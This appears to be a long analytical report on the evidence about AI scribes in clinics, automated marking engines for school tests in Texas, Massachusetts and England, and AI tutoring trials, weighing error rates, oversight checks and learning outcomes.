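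The Wisconsin trial was smaller but lasted longer. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes 66 clinicians randomly divided into three groups, which started using a scribe from Abridge at different times. In this design, known as a stepped wedge, everyone eventually gets the tool, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that the clinicians wrote 71,487 notes over 24 weeks, 38% of them with the scribe.

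Their burnout score fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, with a confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.62. Professional fulfilment, the other main outcome, rose by 0.14 points, but this was not statistically significant by the trial's threshold. The investigators had split the usual 5% allowance for false positives between the two main outcomes, so each needed a p-value below 0.025. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review that covers the trial, gives a p-value of 0.04 for the rise in fulfilment.

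Clinicians spent about 22 fewer minutes a day (0.36 hours) on notes. UW Health reported 30 minutes in its press release, which matches a different result, a half-hour daily fall in work outside working hours. When the investigators excluded the most extreme 3% of observations, that fall shrank to 0.19 hours (about 11 minutes) and was no longer statistically significant. The 22-minute reduction held up under a similar check.

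Abridge could update the scribe during the trial without telling Afshar and Baumann, so they tested every two weeks for changes in its use and in documentation. Consultant360 reports that they found no drift in its performance. Afshar, Resnik and colleagues offer other health systems a guide to this kind of monitoring in *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*. Without such monitoring, a hospital might not notice that an update had made its scribe worse.

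The Wisconsin team had a language model score 7,966 of the notes, which averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy. This is encouraging, but the average can be high even if a few notes are dangerous, and one language model may well miss the kinds of mistake that another makes. Afshar and Baumann's presentation gives no count of adverse events.

### Errors in the drafts

A public audit in Canada gives a much less flattering picture. Ontario's procurement agency, Supply Ontario, sent the same two recordings of simulated consultations to every company that wanted to sell scribes to the province's clinics. Medical professionals then compared the resulting notes with the recordings. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) went through their comments on the 20 vendors that won approval:

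- Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Nine invented content, such as "no masses found" when nobody had mentioned masses.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

These are counts of vendors, so they don't mean that 60% of notes name the wrong drug. Two recordings per vendor are too few to calculate a reliable error rate for any single product. The test may also have understated the errors, because vendors produced the notes on their own premises and could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result, although all of them signed a statement that the notes were unedited.

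Supply Ontario approved these systems because accuracy made up only 4% of the score, while a presence in Ontario made up 30%. Accuracy had no minimum score. A vendor needed 371 points and could earn up to 437 even if it scored zero for accuracy, security and bias controls.

Will Falk, a consultant, objects that the evaluation took place several years ago and that newer systems are better (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) says the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025, so "several years" seems an exaggeration. Falk is probably right that scribes have improved, but more recent evidence suggests they still need to improve further.

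In April 2026 researchers from the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former members of the US military, published a comparison of 11 AI scribes with 18 human clinicians. Both groups wrote notes from recordings of five standardised visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), from UW Medicine in Washington state (unconnected with the Wisconsin trial), reports that the human notes scored higher in every case. According to epocrates, the human notes for a patient with chest pain averaged 42.2 points and the AI notes 34.8.

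The human clinicians had an advantage because they only had to listen to a recording, while a doctor in a clinic also has to examine and talk to the patient. But *For the record* cites other studies in which AI notes did well on organisation and thoroughness, two of the areas where the Veterans' researchers found them weakest.

Published error rates also depend on what researchers count. *Beyond human ears* mentions rates of about 1–3% for invented content, but some studies count only false statements and others include omissions. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, researchers tested a scribe that used video as well as sound to record simulated medication histories. It got 46 of 2,160 items wrong, or about 2%. At that rate, about a third of histories with 20 such items would contain at least one error, assuming errors are independent.

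Few of these studies grade how serious the errors were. An exception is *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, in which physicians scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it. They rated only 356 of the 7,545 notes in the pilot.

| Study | What the assessors measured | Had a clinician already corrected the notes? |
|---|---|---|
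| Auditor General of Ontario | Vendors with wrong drugs, invented content or missing mental health details | No |
| UW Medicine | Quality in ten areas, including accuracy and thoroughness | No |
| *Vision-Enabled AI scribes* | Items that differed from a human's record | No |
| *Quality of Clinical Notes* | Wrongly included content, omissions, inventions and bias | No |
| Lukac and colleagues | How often physicians noticed significant inaccuracies | No, physicians reported problems in the AI's notes |

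None of these results measures the residual error, which is the share of signed notes that still contain a mistake. To estimate it, researchers would have to compare signed notes with the original recordings. That figure would benefit patients far more than another survey of doctors' satisfaction with AI scribes.

### How a missing allergy travels

The scribe's errors in the video study included recording a 145 mg dose as 160 mg and recording a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies. The second kind of error is especially dangerous because "no known allergies" suggests that someone asked the patient about allergies.

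Suppose a patient tells her family doctor in passing that amoxicillin, a common antibiotic, once made her face swell. The scribe leaves this out and writes "no known allergies". The doctor skims the note between appointments and signs it. Six months later the patient goes to an urgent-care clinic with a chest infection, and a doctor there reads the record and prescribes amoxicillin. If the scribe also filled in the allergy list, the clinic's prescribing software raises no alert. An AI tool that summarises her record for a specialist then repeats the entry, so the scribe's mistake now appears in three documents.

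Most such errors will never hurt anyone. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients who mention a drug allergy, a scribe that leaves the allergy out of 1% of their notes makes 100 errors. If doctors catch 60 of those errors, 40 remain. If one in ten of the remaining patients later needs the drug, and prescribers ask about allergies again half the time, two patients receive it. The outcome in this example depends heavily on someone asking the patient again. Doctronic's renewal system in Utah does ask, so it would have another chance to catch an omission that a system reading only the record would miss.

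### Medical-device rules and the signature

Doctors can use many AI scribes without the regulatory approval that drugs and pacemakers require. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software from the FDA's definition of a medical device, including administrative tools and certain software that stores or displays patient records without interpreting them. A vendor that sells its scribe purely for documentation can argue that this exclusion applies. The Act excludes software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment only under certain conditions, one of which is that the clinician can independently review the basis for the recommendation.

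Under NHS England's guidance of April 2025, software that uses generative AI to summarise speech is probably a medical device, unlike software that only transcribes it, which probably isn't. The Auditor General of Ontario reports that, under this guidance, NHS organisations should use only scribes registered as Class I devices with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. This is stricter than the American approach, but Class I is the lowest risk category, and manufacturers in it generally declare their own compliance. Registration is therefore weak evidence that anyone independent has tested a scribe's accuracy.

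Rules based on a product's intended purpose are also not well suited to a product that can generate false content. In Ontario's test, some systems added blood tests or a therapy referral to the treatment plan when nobody in the recording had mentioned them. The vendors may have intended their products only to document the visit, but the doctor still received a treatment suggestion written as if it were her own.

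Once a clinician signs a note drafted by an AI scribe, her colleagues can't tell which sentences record her decisions and which she merely failed to delete. The vendor can answer any complaint by saying that it supplied a draft for her to check. Her signature therefore moves much of the practical responsibility to her, even though she may have had no say in which scribe her employer bought.

Ontario didn't even require that signature. Official guidelines called for doctors to review the notes, but the scribes had no compulsory step for confirming that they had. The Auditor General, Shelley Spence, recommended adding one. This would make it clearer who had accepted a note, but doctors could still confirm without reading it. Hospitals could also track how much of each draft doctors change, as *Quality of Clinical Notes* did with data from the vendor, but a low figure could mean either that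 the drafts are good or that nobody is reading them. When Spence's own doctor used a scribe, she asked the doctor to check the transcript because her voice didn't sound the way it usually does.

### The time it takes to check

Vendors argue that scribes reduce clerical work and let doctors pay attention to their patients, and many doctors agree. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a study of 263 clinicians at six US health systems, the burnout rate in outpatient clinics fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study had no control group, so some of that fall might have happened anyway. *With ambient AI, 93% of doctors can give patients “full attention”* (Berg, 2025) describes similar reports from staff at Sutter Health in California. Patients interviewed at UW Health also found their clinicians more attentive, although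 only 20 of the 856 people invited took part.

AI scribes save less time than doctors tend to think. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most clinicians reported saving hours a week outside clinic time, but software logs showed that they spent an average of 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a larger study, which compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who didn't and found that scribes saved about 16 minutes of documentation a day. However, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, rates the evidence for time savings as low in certainty.

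Careful checking may use up the time that scribes are meant to save. TechTarget raised this concern about the Veterans' study, asking whether scribes reduce doctors' work or just give them something new to supervise. The trials don't resolve this, because they measured the time saved with whatever amount of checking the doctors happened to do. At UCLA, an extra 80 seconds of checking per AI-drafted note would have cancelled Nabla's average saving, and reading a 500-word note properly takes about two minutes.

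Doctors who check the drafts properly may still benefit from scribes. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a simulation in primary care, found that documentation took up 36.3% of a visit without a scribe and 11.2% with one, even though providers spent extra time reviewing and editing the notes. Rebecca Mishuris of Mass General Brigham thinks the modest time savings are unlikely to explain the whole improvement in burnout. If correcting a draft is less tiring than writing a note from scratch, a scribe could be worth having even if it saved no time. But part of the relief may come from no longer having to remember every detail, and a doctor who has stopped trying to is less likely to notice what the draft leaves out.

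The case for AI scribes is weaker where they replace human scribes. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a pilot in which emergency physicians spent 4.3 minutes on each adult patient's notes with an AI scribe, against 1.8 minutes with a human one. At UW Health, the number of clinicians using remote human scribes has fallen from 250 to 35, which Afshar and Baumann say cut costs by $4.4 million. Outpatient clinics may differ from emergency departments, but if doctors there also spend longer on notes with an AI scribe than with a human one, some of that saving came from shifting work back to them.

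## Automated marking of school tests

In the Texas state reading tests, a program called an automated scoring engine marks all the pupils' written answers, and nobody reads most of them before the marks come out. In spring 2024 the engine's mark was final for about 72% of 9.7 million answers, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. Massachusetts also uses an engine to mark essays. People check a share of the marks in both states, but schools have still found many marks that the state later changed.

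### How a company builds an engine

To build a marking engine, developers start with thousands of essays that trained markers have scored against a rubric, which sets out what an answer must do to earn each mark. They fit a statistical model to most of these essays so that it can predict the mark from the text, then test it on the rest. For the writing section of its college admissions test, ACT (2026) used about 14,000 hand-marked essays for fitting and testing. The engine predicts the mark a trained marker would have given, so if the markers were too harsh on some kind of essay, the engine probably will be too.

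Texas repeats part of this process during marking. Cambium, the company behind the engine, first fits it to answers from earlier trials. Once real answers arrive, people mark a random tenth of them, and Cambium refits the model to the early part of that sample and marks everything again. In KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026), state officials stress that the engine differs from generative AI because it doesn't learn from one answer to the next. That's true, but the refit changes the model partway through the marking.

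An answer can reach a human marker in Texas by three routes:

- It falls in the random 10%, which the state uses to monitor both the engine and the markers.
- The engine flags it as unusual, for instance because of its vocabulary.
- The engine's confidence in its own mark is in the lowest tenth.

The human mark then replaces the engine's. Markers don't see the engine's mark, which protects them from automation bias. The three routes are meant to cover about a quarter of answers, and covered 28% in spring 2024. Some answers get no human reader by design. For example, essays of fewer than nine words automatically score zero.

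The third route is a form of escalation. The Texas Education Agency found that the engine matched human markers poorly on answers it marked with low confidence, so it was escalating hard cases.

### Quadratic weighted kappa

Before approving an engine, testing agencies want to know how closely it matches human markers. The usual measure is quadratic weighted kappa. It takes the gap between the two marks for each essay and squares it, so a gap of two marks counts four times as much as a gap of one. It then compares the total with what chance would produce:

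κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²O_ij / Σ(i − j)²E_ij

Here O_ij is the number of essays that got mark i from a person and mark j from the engine. E_ij is the number expected if the person's marks and the engine's marks were each shuffled at random among the essays. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a person and an engine each mark 100 essays from 0 to 2:

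| | Engine gives 0 | Engine gives 1 | Engine gives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person gives 0 | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| Person gives 1 | 6 | 28 | 6 |
| Person gives 2 | 0 | 6 | 24 |

The two markers agree on 76 essays and differ by one mark on 24, so the numerator is 24. If the marks were in random order, 48 essays would differ by one mark and 18 by two. A two-mark difference counts four times as much as a one-mark difference, so the denominator is 48 + (18 × 4) = 120, and kappa is 1 − 24/120 = 0.80. If the 24 disagreements were instead between a 0 and a 2, the numerator would be 96 and kappa would fall to 0.20, although the agreement rate would still be 76%.

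Kappa is more informative than a plain agreement rate, but it still measures only agreement. Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exam regulator, argues that agreement with human marks can't show that an engine's marks are valid. An engine might match human markers quite well by rewarding long essays, since good essays tend to be long, and pupils would soon learn to pad their essays.

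A kappa also has to be judged against the agreement between two human markers, which falls short of 1 too. Texas has second markers read some answers so that it can make this comparison. In spring 2024, all 24 written questions met the state's criteria on the random sample. This is reassuring, but the technical report mostly documents Cambium's own procedures, and the company has an interest in the result.

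### The Massachusetts error

In 2025 the engine gave wrong marks to about 1,400 of roughly 750,000 essays (0.19%) in the Massachusetts state tests, known as MCAS. According to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), the error came to light in mid-July, when a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some pupils' marks didn't fit their essays and told the principal and district leaders. Two essays seemed to be off by one and two points. A third had scored zero out of seven, and Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, gave it a six.

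The teacher was looking at preliminary results, which the state sends to districts each year so that they can report problems. Cognia, the state's testing contractor, then investigated and had the affected essays re-marked. The state says it also rechecked the spread of scores in randomly selected batches and had resolved the problem by early August. Families usually receive full reports in the autumn, so the correction probably came in time for most of them.

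The state attributed the error to a temporary "technical issue" and gave no further detail, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether it could happen again. The state also said the error affected one or two pupils on average in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays across 145 districts is an average of nearly ten per district.

The Massachusetts education department (DESE) specifies in *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* that people should check 10% of the engine's marks in grades 3–8 (roughly ages 8 to 14). In grade 10, the engine and a person each mark every essay. If all the wrong marks were in grades 3–8 and the checks were random, human markers should have read about 140 of the 1,400 wrongly marked essays, but the state learned of the problem from the districts.

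Perhaps the fault arose after the checks, for example when the scores moved between computer systems. Or perhaps the checkers disagreed with those 140 marks and nobody noticed a pattern, because markers disagree all the time. Kappa would hardly have revealed the fault. If the engine in the worked example also gave a zero to one essay in 500 that deserved a two, kappa would fall only from 0.80 to 0.79. A state that monitors average agreement could easily miss this kind of fault, but would catch it by investigating every gap of four or more points.

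Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking 10% may not be enough for results that matter this much. But even with a 20% check, a person would have read only about 280 of the wrongly scored essays. Having people read every normal-length essay that scores zero would probably be cheaper. This would have caught the worst of the three Lowell errors, but not the other two.

### Complaints and re-marking in Texas

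Texas began using its automated marking engine in December 2023 on the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness, or STAAR. Complaints about the number of zeros soon followed. Stephanie Elizalde, the superintendent in Dallas, told NBC DFW that 45% to 50% of pupils, depending on the grade, were scoring zero on written answers.

State officials blamed other causes for the zeros. Many of the pupils who sat the December tests were retaking them. The Texas Education Agency also points out that it had redesigned the essay questions and their rubric in spring 2023, when people still marked everything. Under the new rubric, an essay that gets zero for its ideas also gets zero for spelling and grammar. ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, from a regional education service centre, adds that many of the pupils with zeros had gone off topic or hadn't answered the question.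 These explanations are plausible, but because the redesign and automated marking were introduced in the same year, the number of zeros can't show which was responsible. The useful test is whether a second reader would also give a zero.

Texas school districts can ask for a person to re-mark written answers in the reading tests. Requests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. Re-marking raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026, about one for every five requests. Dallas sent in more than 5,100 tests and got higher scores on 34%. The district estimates that re-marking, including some that the state did automatically, improved the official ratings of five schools. Ratings matter to districts because Texas can replace a district's elected board if one of its schools does badly for several years.

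Allison Matney of the Texas Center for School Accountability thinks requests have grown because more superintendents know they can make them. Rachel White of the University of Texas at Austin thinks teachers who read the essays increasingly disagree with the marks. The figures fit Matney's explanation slightly better. Requests nearly tripled in 2026 while corrections only doubled, as would happen if districts were sending in weaker cases. However, the state had by then begun to re-mark some of the strongest cases itself, which would also make corrections grow more slowly than requests.

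That automatic re-marking began in December 2025. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Updated December 2025 STAAR Administration Reporting Events*, it covers essays in the reading tests when a pupil's total is within one point of the next performance level. It is free and no teacher has to request it, so it is a sensible way to use a limited number of human markers. However, a pupil who just misses a level gets a second reading, while a pupil who just reaches one does not, even though the engine may have marked that pupil's essay too high. If the engine marks essays too high as often as too low, correcting only the low marks will increase the number of pupils who reach each level, even if their writing has not improved.

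Not every wrong mark in Texas came from the engine. In September 2026 the state corrected the marks for some answers of only a word, number or phrase, which raised the ratings of nine schools and five districts. The engine had marked none of those answers, according to a state spokesman quoted by Texas Public Radio (2026).

### Why re-marked answers don't give an error rate

Dallas chose which tests to send for re-marking, so the share whose scores went up, a third, can't be used as the engine's error rate on all Dallas essays. A district has little reason to query a mark that looks right or too high, and it pays $50 for each re-marked test whose score doesn't change.

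Suppose a district has 1,000 essays, and the engine marks 100 of them too low. Teachers spot 80 of these and send them back, along with 45 others that they misjudge. If the re-markers get every essay right, 80 of the 125 scores go up. The success rate for re-mark requests is then 64%, although only 10% of all the essays were marked too low. If the teachers misjudged fewer essays, the success rate would be even higher, with no change in the engine's accuracy.

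Districts around San Antonio chose in very different ways, as KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) shows:

| District | How it chose | Tests sent | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northside | Used a model to pick schools, then sent tests from one | 60 | 3 reached a higher level (5%) |
| Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City | Not stated | 597 | 144 scores changed (24%) |
| Somerset | Sent a few cases left over after the automatic re-marking | 4 | 3 scores rose (75%) |
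| North East | Reviewed scores and decided it wasn't worthwhile | 0 | – |

Rates ranged from 5% to 75% with the same engine and pool of markers, partly because Northside counted only changes of level. Another district, which KSAT doesn't name, sent tests that were two points short of the next level because the state was already handling those one point short.

The 13,300 higher scores amount to about 0.4% of the state's 3.2 million reading tests. That can't be the error rate either, because nobody re-read most of the other tests. A second marker would probably raise somewhere between 0.4% and 20% of the scores, which is too wide a range to be of much use. The random tenth of tests that people mark anyway is much better evidence, because it can be used to measure how often a person disagrees with the engine, in which direction and by how much, whether or not a teacher complained.

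Comparisons within one district's requests are more informative, since the same officials chose what to send back. *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right*, from the Texas teachers' association ATPE, reports that in 2025 Dallas got higher scores on about 35% of the written answers it sent back, but on 85% of its third-grade tests. The statewide third-grade rate was 70% at that point. The large gap between Dallas's two rates suggests that something went wrong specifically with that year's third-grade marking, although officials may have picked the third-grade cases more carefully.

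Human markers had given 42% of the marks that went up in 2026, so human markers overruled other human markers in more than 5,000 cases. If people still mark about 28% of answers, a human mark was nearly twice as likely to go up as one from the engine. This is weak evidence that the engine is the better marker, because people get the hard and unusual answers.

### Language models as markers

The engines in these disputes do one narrow job. General language models could mark almost any subject without thousands of hand-marked essays for each question, which is why exam boards are interested in them. Williamson compares four kinds of system:

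| Type of system | Can experts fully explain a mark? | Does the same answer always get the same mark? | Where bias can come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine that uses features chosen by its designers | Yes | Yes | Human marks |
| Neural network trained on marked answers | No | Yes | Human marks |
| Language model trained further on marked answers | No | Not necessarily | Human marks and other training data |
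| General language model that follows instructions | No | Not necessarily | Other training data |

The third column is a problem for language models. If a pupil's essay could get a four on one run and a five on the next, the mark is partly luck. Human markers vary too, but consistency is supposed to be a main advantage of machines. An exam board could run the model several times and average the marks, and send the essay to a person if the marks were far apart. It couldn't rely on the model's stated confidence instead, since Williamson notes that this may not match its accuracy.

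*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, July 2026) tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 model that had been trained further on 480 essays. The model marked 12,100 other essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, by writers with 11 different first languages. It put 78% of them in the same proficiency band as the official result and was almost never more than one band out. Its kappa was 0.70, lower than in the worked example even though the agreement rate was slightly higher. This can happen when most essays fall in one or two bands, because chance alone then produces a lot of agreement.

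Within every band, the model gave higher scores to writers with European first languages than to writers with East Asian ones, a pattern hidden in the overall figures. Gayed found that the mix of essays in the extra training didn't explain it. A band covers a range of ability, so some of the gap might reflect real differences in the writing. The writers weren't schoolchildren, but a school system with many pupils who speak another language at home would still be unwise to approve a marker on its overall kappa alone. Texas does at least break down its engine's agreement by pupil group.

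Language models can also write reasons for a mark, which might make it easier to check. In *Exploring the Utilities of the Rationales from Large Language Models*, Jiao, Choi and Hua (2025) used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to write rationales for a standard set of essays, then compared scoring based on the rationales with scoring based on the essays themselves. Using the essays generally gave a higher kappa, so the rationales had presumably left out something that mattered, and a reviewer who reads only the rationales may miss it too. But the rationales did better at identifying essays that deserved a zero, which were rare in the data. That result is worth following up because zeros have caused so much trouble in Texas and Massachusetts.

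### The case for automation

The Texas agency estimates that marking everything by hand would take four to five times as many markers, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay results, KSAT reports. The extra cost is roughly $5 or $6 for each pupil who sat a reading test, which isn't a huge sum for a mark that can decide whether a teenager graduates. Hiring several times as many competent markers for a few weeks a year may be harder than finding the money.

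Fast marking also helps schools plan extra teaching, because they learn sooner which pupils need it. Crocker-Roberge made this point even after finding the error in Lowell. A pupil whose mark is wrong may benefit less. News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that re-marked results arrive weeks after term ends, and until then some pupils believe they have failed. Districts also bear some of the cost, which at $50 per test would come to $22,650 for the 453 unchanged tests from Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City.

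The strongest argument in principle for automated marking is that it applies a uniform standard. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, by the e-Assessment Association, a professional body that promotes technology in assessment, points out that human markers get tired and that their standards drift. An engine applies the same model to every essay. The response mentions one project in which AI matched carefully moderated marks more than 91% of the time over tens of thousands of answers, and sent answers it marked with low confidence to people. It doesn't name the project or say how far off the other marks were. But uniformity also means that an engine that misjudges one kind of essay will misjudge it for every pupil who writes that way, while the mistakes of thousands of human markers partly cancel out.

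Other American states seem to find the case persuasive. Government Technology reports that New Jersey has been moving away from having both a machine and a person mark each piece of writing.

### Ofqual's rule on sole marking

In England, by contrast, the exams regulator Ofqual told all exam boards in September 2023 that they may not use AI as the sole marker of a student's work. Ofqual (2024) explains that its rules require human judgement in marking, and that it considers the risk of bias, inaccuracy and unexplained marks too great in exams that affect people's careers. The requirement for human judgement follows from Ofqual's rule that an assessor is "a person", quoted in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, a notice from the awarding body Gateway Qualifications. A better model could reduce the risks enough to satisfy Ofqual, but Ofqual would still have to change the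 wording of its rule before AI could be the sole marker. The EU's AI Act is less strict. It classes systems that assess pupils as high-risk but does not ban them from marking.

Ofqual has held to this position. In January, Ofqual (2026) wrote that AI is "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking, but is promising for training markers and checking their work. It updated its policy in July, but BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* reproduces a notice saying that the approach "remains the same". Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework* reports that Ofqual's head, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that AI could usefully spot unexpected patterns in examiners' marks. A person still decides each mark when AI is used this way.

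According to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026), Bauckham also said that students should be able to ask why they got a mark, and that appeals would be "complex and difficult" if AI had been the main marker. Texas is some evidence against the second claim, since human markers there re-marked answers in response to more than 64,000 requests in a year. But pupils can't learn from a new mark why the first one was wrong, and nobody could fully explain the marks given by most modern engines.

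The Texas system and the Massachusetts system for grades 3–8 would both break Ofqual's rule, because most answers get no human mark. Massachusetts' grade 10 system, which uses one mark from a person and one from the engine, might be acceptable. Williamson also considers AI forbidden as the "primary" marker, and says that how much human involvement is enough remains an open question for regulators. Having a person mark every answer as well would remove much of the saving. Exam boards would keep the saving if people only monitored the statistics, but they might overlook another case like that of the 1,400 essays.

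## AI tutoring in schools

AI tutors work with pupils who are still learning, unlike marking engines, which assess finished work. Most new tutors are language-model chatbots that explain ideas, ask questions and respond to mistakes. They can tell a pupil something false, though anyone who knows the subject could spot the error by reading the conversation. They can also do so much of the thinking for a pupil that she learns less than she would have on her own, and this may not be apparent from any single message.

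Governments are interested in AI tutoring because human tutoring works but is expensive. Ámbito's *La educación personalizada dejó de ser un privilegio*, a newspaper column, cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which tutoring raised attainment by an average of 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 64th percentile. The column also reports that in January 2026 the UK's Department for Education announced AI tutoring tools for up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils. By June the department had chosen six companies to help develop them, according to Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026).

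### The LearnLM trial

The best-known British evidence is a randomised trial by Google and Eedi, a maths platform used by hundreds of UK secondary schools. In May and June 2025, they tested LearnLM, a Google model trained further for teaching, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025).

A pupil on the Eedi platform might be asked to work out 2r² − 4r when r = −2 and choose from four answers. Eedi links each wrong answer to a common misconception, which suggests where the pupil went wrong. The trial randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive only a pre-written hint after a wrong answer and 74 to receive a live chat. It also randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor alone or LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. The same 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, did both jobs.

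In a supervised chat, the platform gave LearnLM the question, the pupil's answer, the likely misconception and an explanation of the correct answer. LearnLM drafted a short message, usually a question to help the pupil find the mistake. The tutor approved, edited or replaced every draft before the pupil saw it, and took responsibility for what was sent.

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. Tutors approved 74.4% of them unchanged, or 76.4% including those where they changed only one or two characters, usually to delete an emoji. Google and Eedi found five factual errors (0.1%) and no harmful content. One error gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and another misquoted the pupil's answer.

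However, the search for errors covered only the 926 drafts that tutors had changed. The count leaves out any false statement that a tutor approved by mistake, so 0.1% is a minimum. Google Cloud nevertheless advertises it as the share of all messages that contained factual errors. The true figure was probably still low. If tutors caught only a quarter of the errors, there were about 20, or 0.6% of messages. But LearnLM was given the right answer each time, and an AI tutor for history or literature often wouldn't be.

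None of the 3,617 messages contained harmful content, but this is limited evidence of safety because at most 74 pupils received them. By the rule of three, the share of pupils who would encounter harmful content could be as high as 4%.

### What the pupils learned

Google and Eedi measured success at three points after the wrong answer:

| What the pupil got right | Pre-written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with a human tutor |
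|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, on a second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| The first question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the most interesting because pupils had to answer a new question without help. LearnLM with a tutor did 5.5 percentage points better than a tutor alone, but the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points. Google and Eedi put the probability of a real advantage at 93.6%. They call the advantage "clear", which is too strong when the result is compatible with no difference. The AI drafts don't seem to have made the tutors worse.

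The trial has other limits. It covered one subject for seven weeks, in schools with few pupils who speak another language at home. The next-topic question came on the same day as the tutoring. Because pupils switched between the two kinds of chat, the trial couldn't measure the effect of using either one for months. Some tutors also said they had picked up better questions from LearnLM, which may have improved their solo sessions and narrowed the gap. Google and Eedi ran and analysed the trial themselves, although Eedi has since written that the trial is "not definitive proof".

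Every result in the right-hand column also comes from LearnLM working with a qualified teacher, who rewrote or edited about a quarter of its drafts, so the trial doesn't show how LearnLM would perform alone. In a small role-play after the trial, tutors managed about 41 sessions an hour when supervising LearnLM, compared with 35 when tutoring alone, which cut the estimated cost per session from £1.00 to 86p. The teacher accounted for nearly all of that 86p and the model for less than half a penny, so anyone who wants cheap tutoring for hundreds of thousands of pupils will be tempted to remove the teacher.

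### Why a correct message can be bad tutoring

Tutors mostly edited LearnLM's messages to change the pace or tone, and rarely because LearnLM was wrong. In 44.3% of the edits they changed the pace, usually because the pupil had understood and wanted to move on while LearnLM kept asking her to explain. One tutor said that pupils became frustrated and lost interest in the question. Another 19.5% of the edits changed the tone. LearnLM's questions were often mathematically sound, but a 14-year-old who finds them irritating may stop using the chat.

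An AI tutor can also be too helpful. In the earlier example, it could correctly tell the pupil that (−2)² is 4, that −4 × −2 is 8, and that the answer is 2 × 4 + 8 = 16. She would then get the question right on her second attempt, and this would count as a success in the first row of the table, even if she still couldn't square a negative number. Somebody would have to give her a different question, without help, to find out whether she can.

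*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment showing that success in practice can be misleading. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in 2025. The experiment took place in autumn 2023 at a large Turkish high school, with nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes. PsyPost reports that the pupils had four 90-minute maths sessions. Some practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, some with one that gave hints but withheld answers, and some without AI.

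According to KQED, pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. Pupils with the tutor version solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well in the exam as those without AI. The safeguards therefore largely removed the harm but didn't improve exam scores. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that both chatbots worked very well. The pupils were no better placed to judge, since Knowledge at Wharton reports that those with AI were too optimistic about what they had learned.

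Current models are far better at maths than GPT-4, but that may not help pupils learn. Bastani and colleagues think pupils used the chatbot as a crutch, and pupils could be even more tempted to rely on one that solves more of the problems.

### Later trials

More recent trials don't all find harm, even with ordinary chatbots. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. All took a test without AI immediately afterwards. Those who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on that test, and 3.9 points higher (0.21 SD) on another a week later.

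The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Contractor and Reyes held study time roughly constant and paid students according to their performance, so students had little reason to rush. Outside a laboratory, pupils can use AI to get their homework over with. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), an analysis of logs from the maths platform ALEKS, reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and how much they learned. This analysis is weaker evidence than an experiment, and four of its authors work for the company that owns ALEKS.

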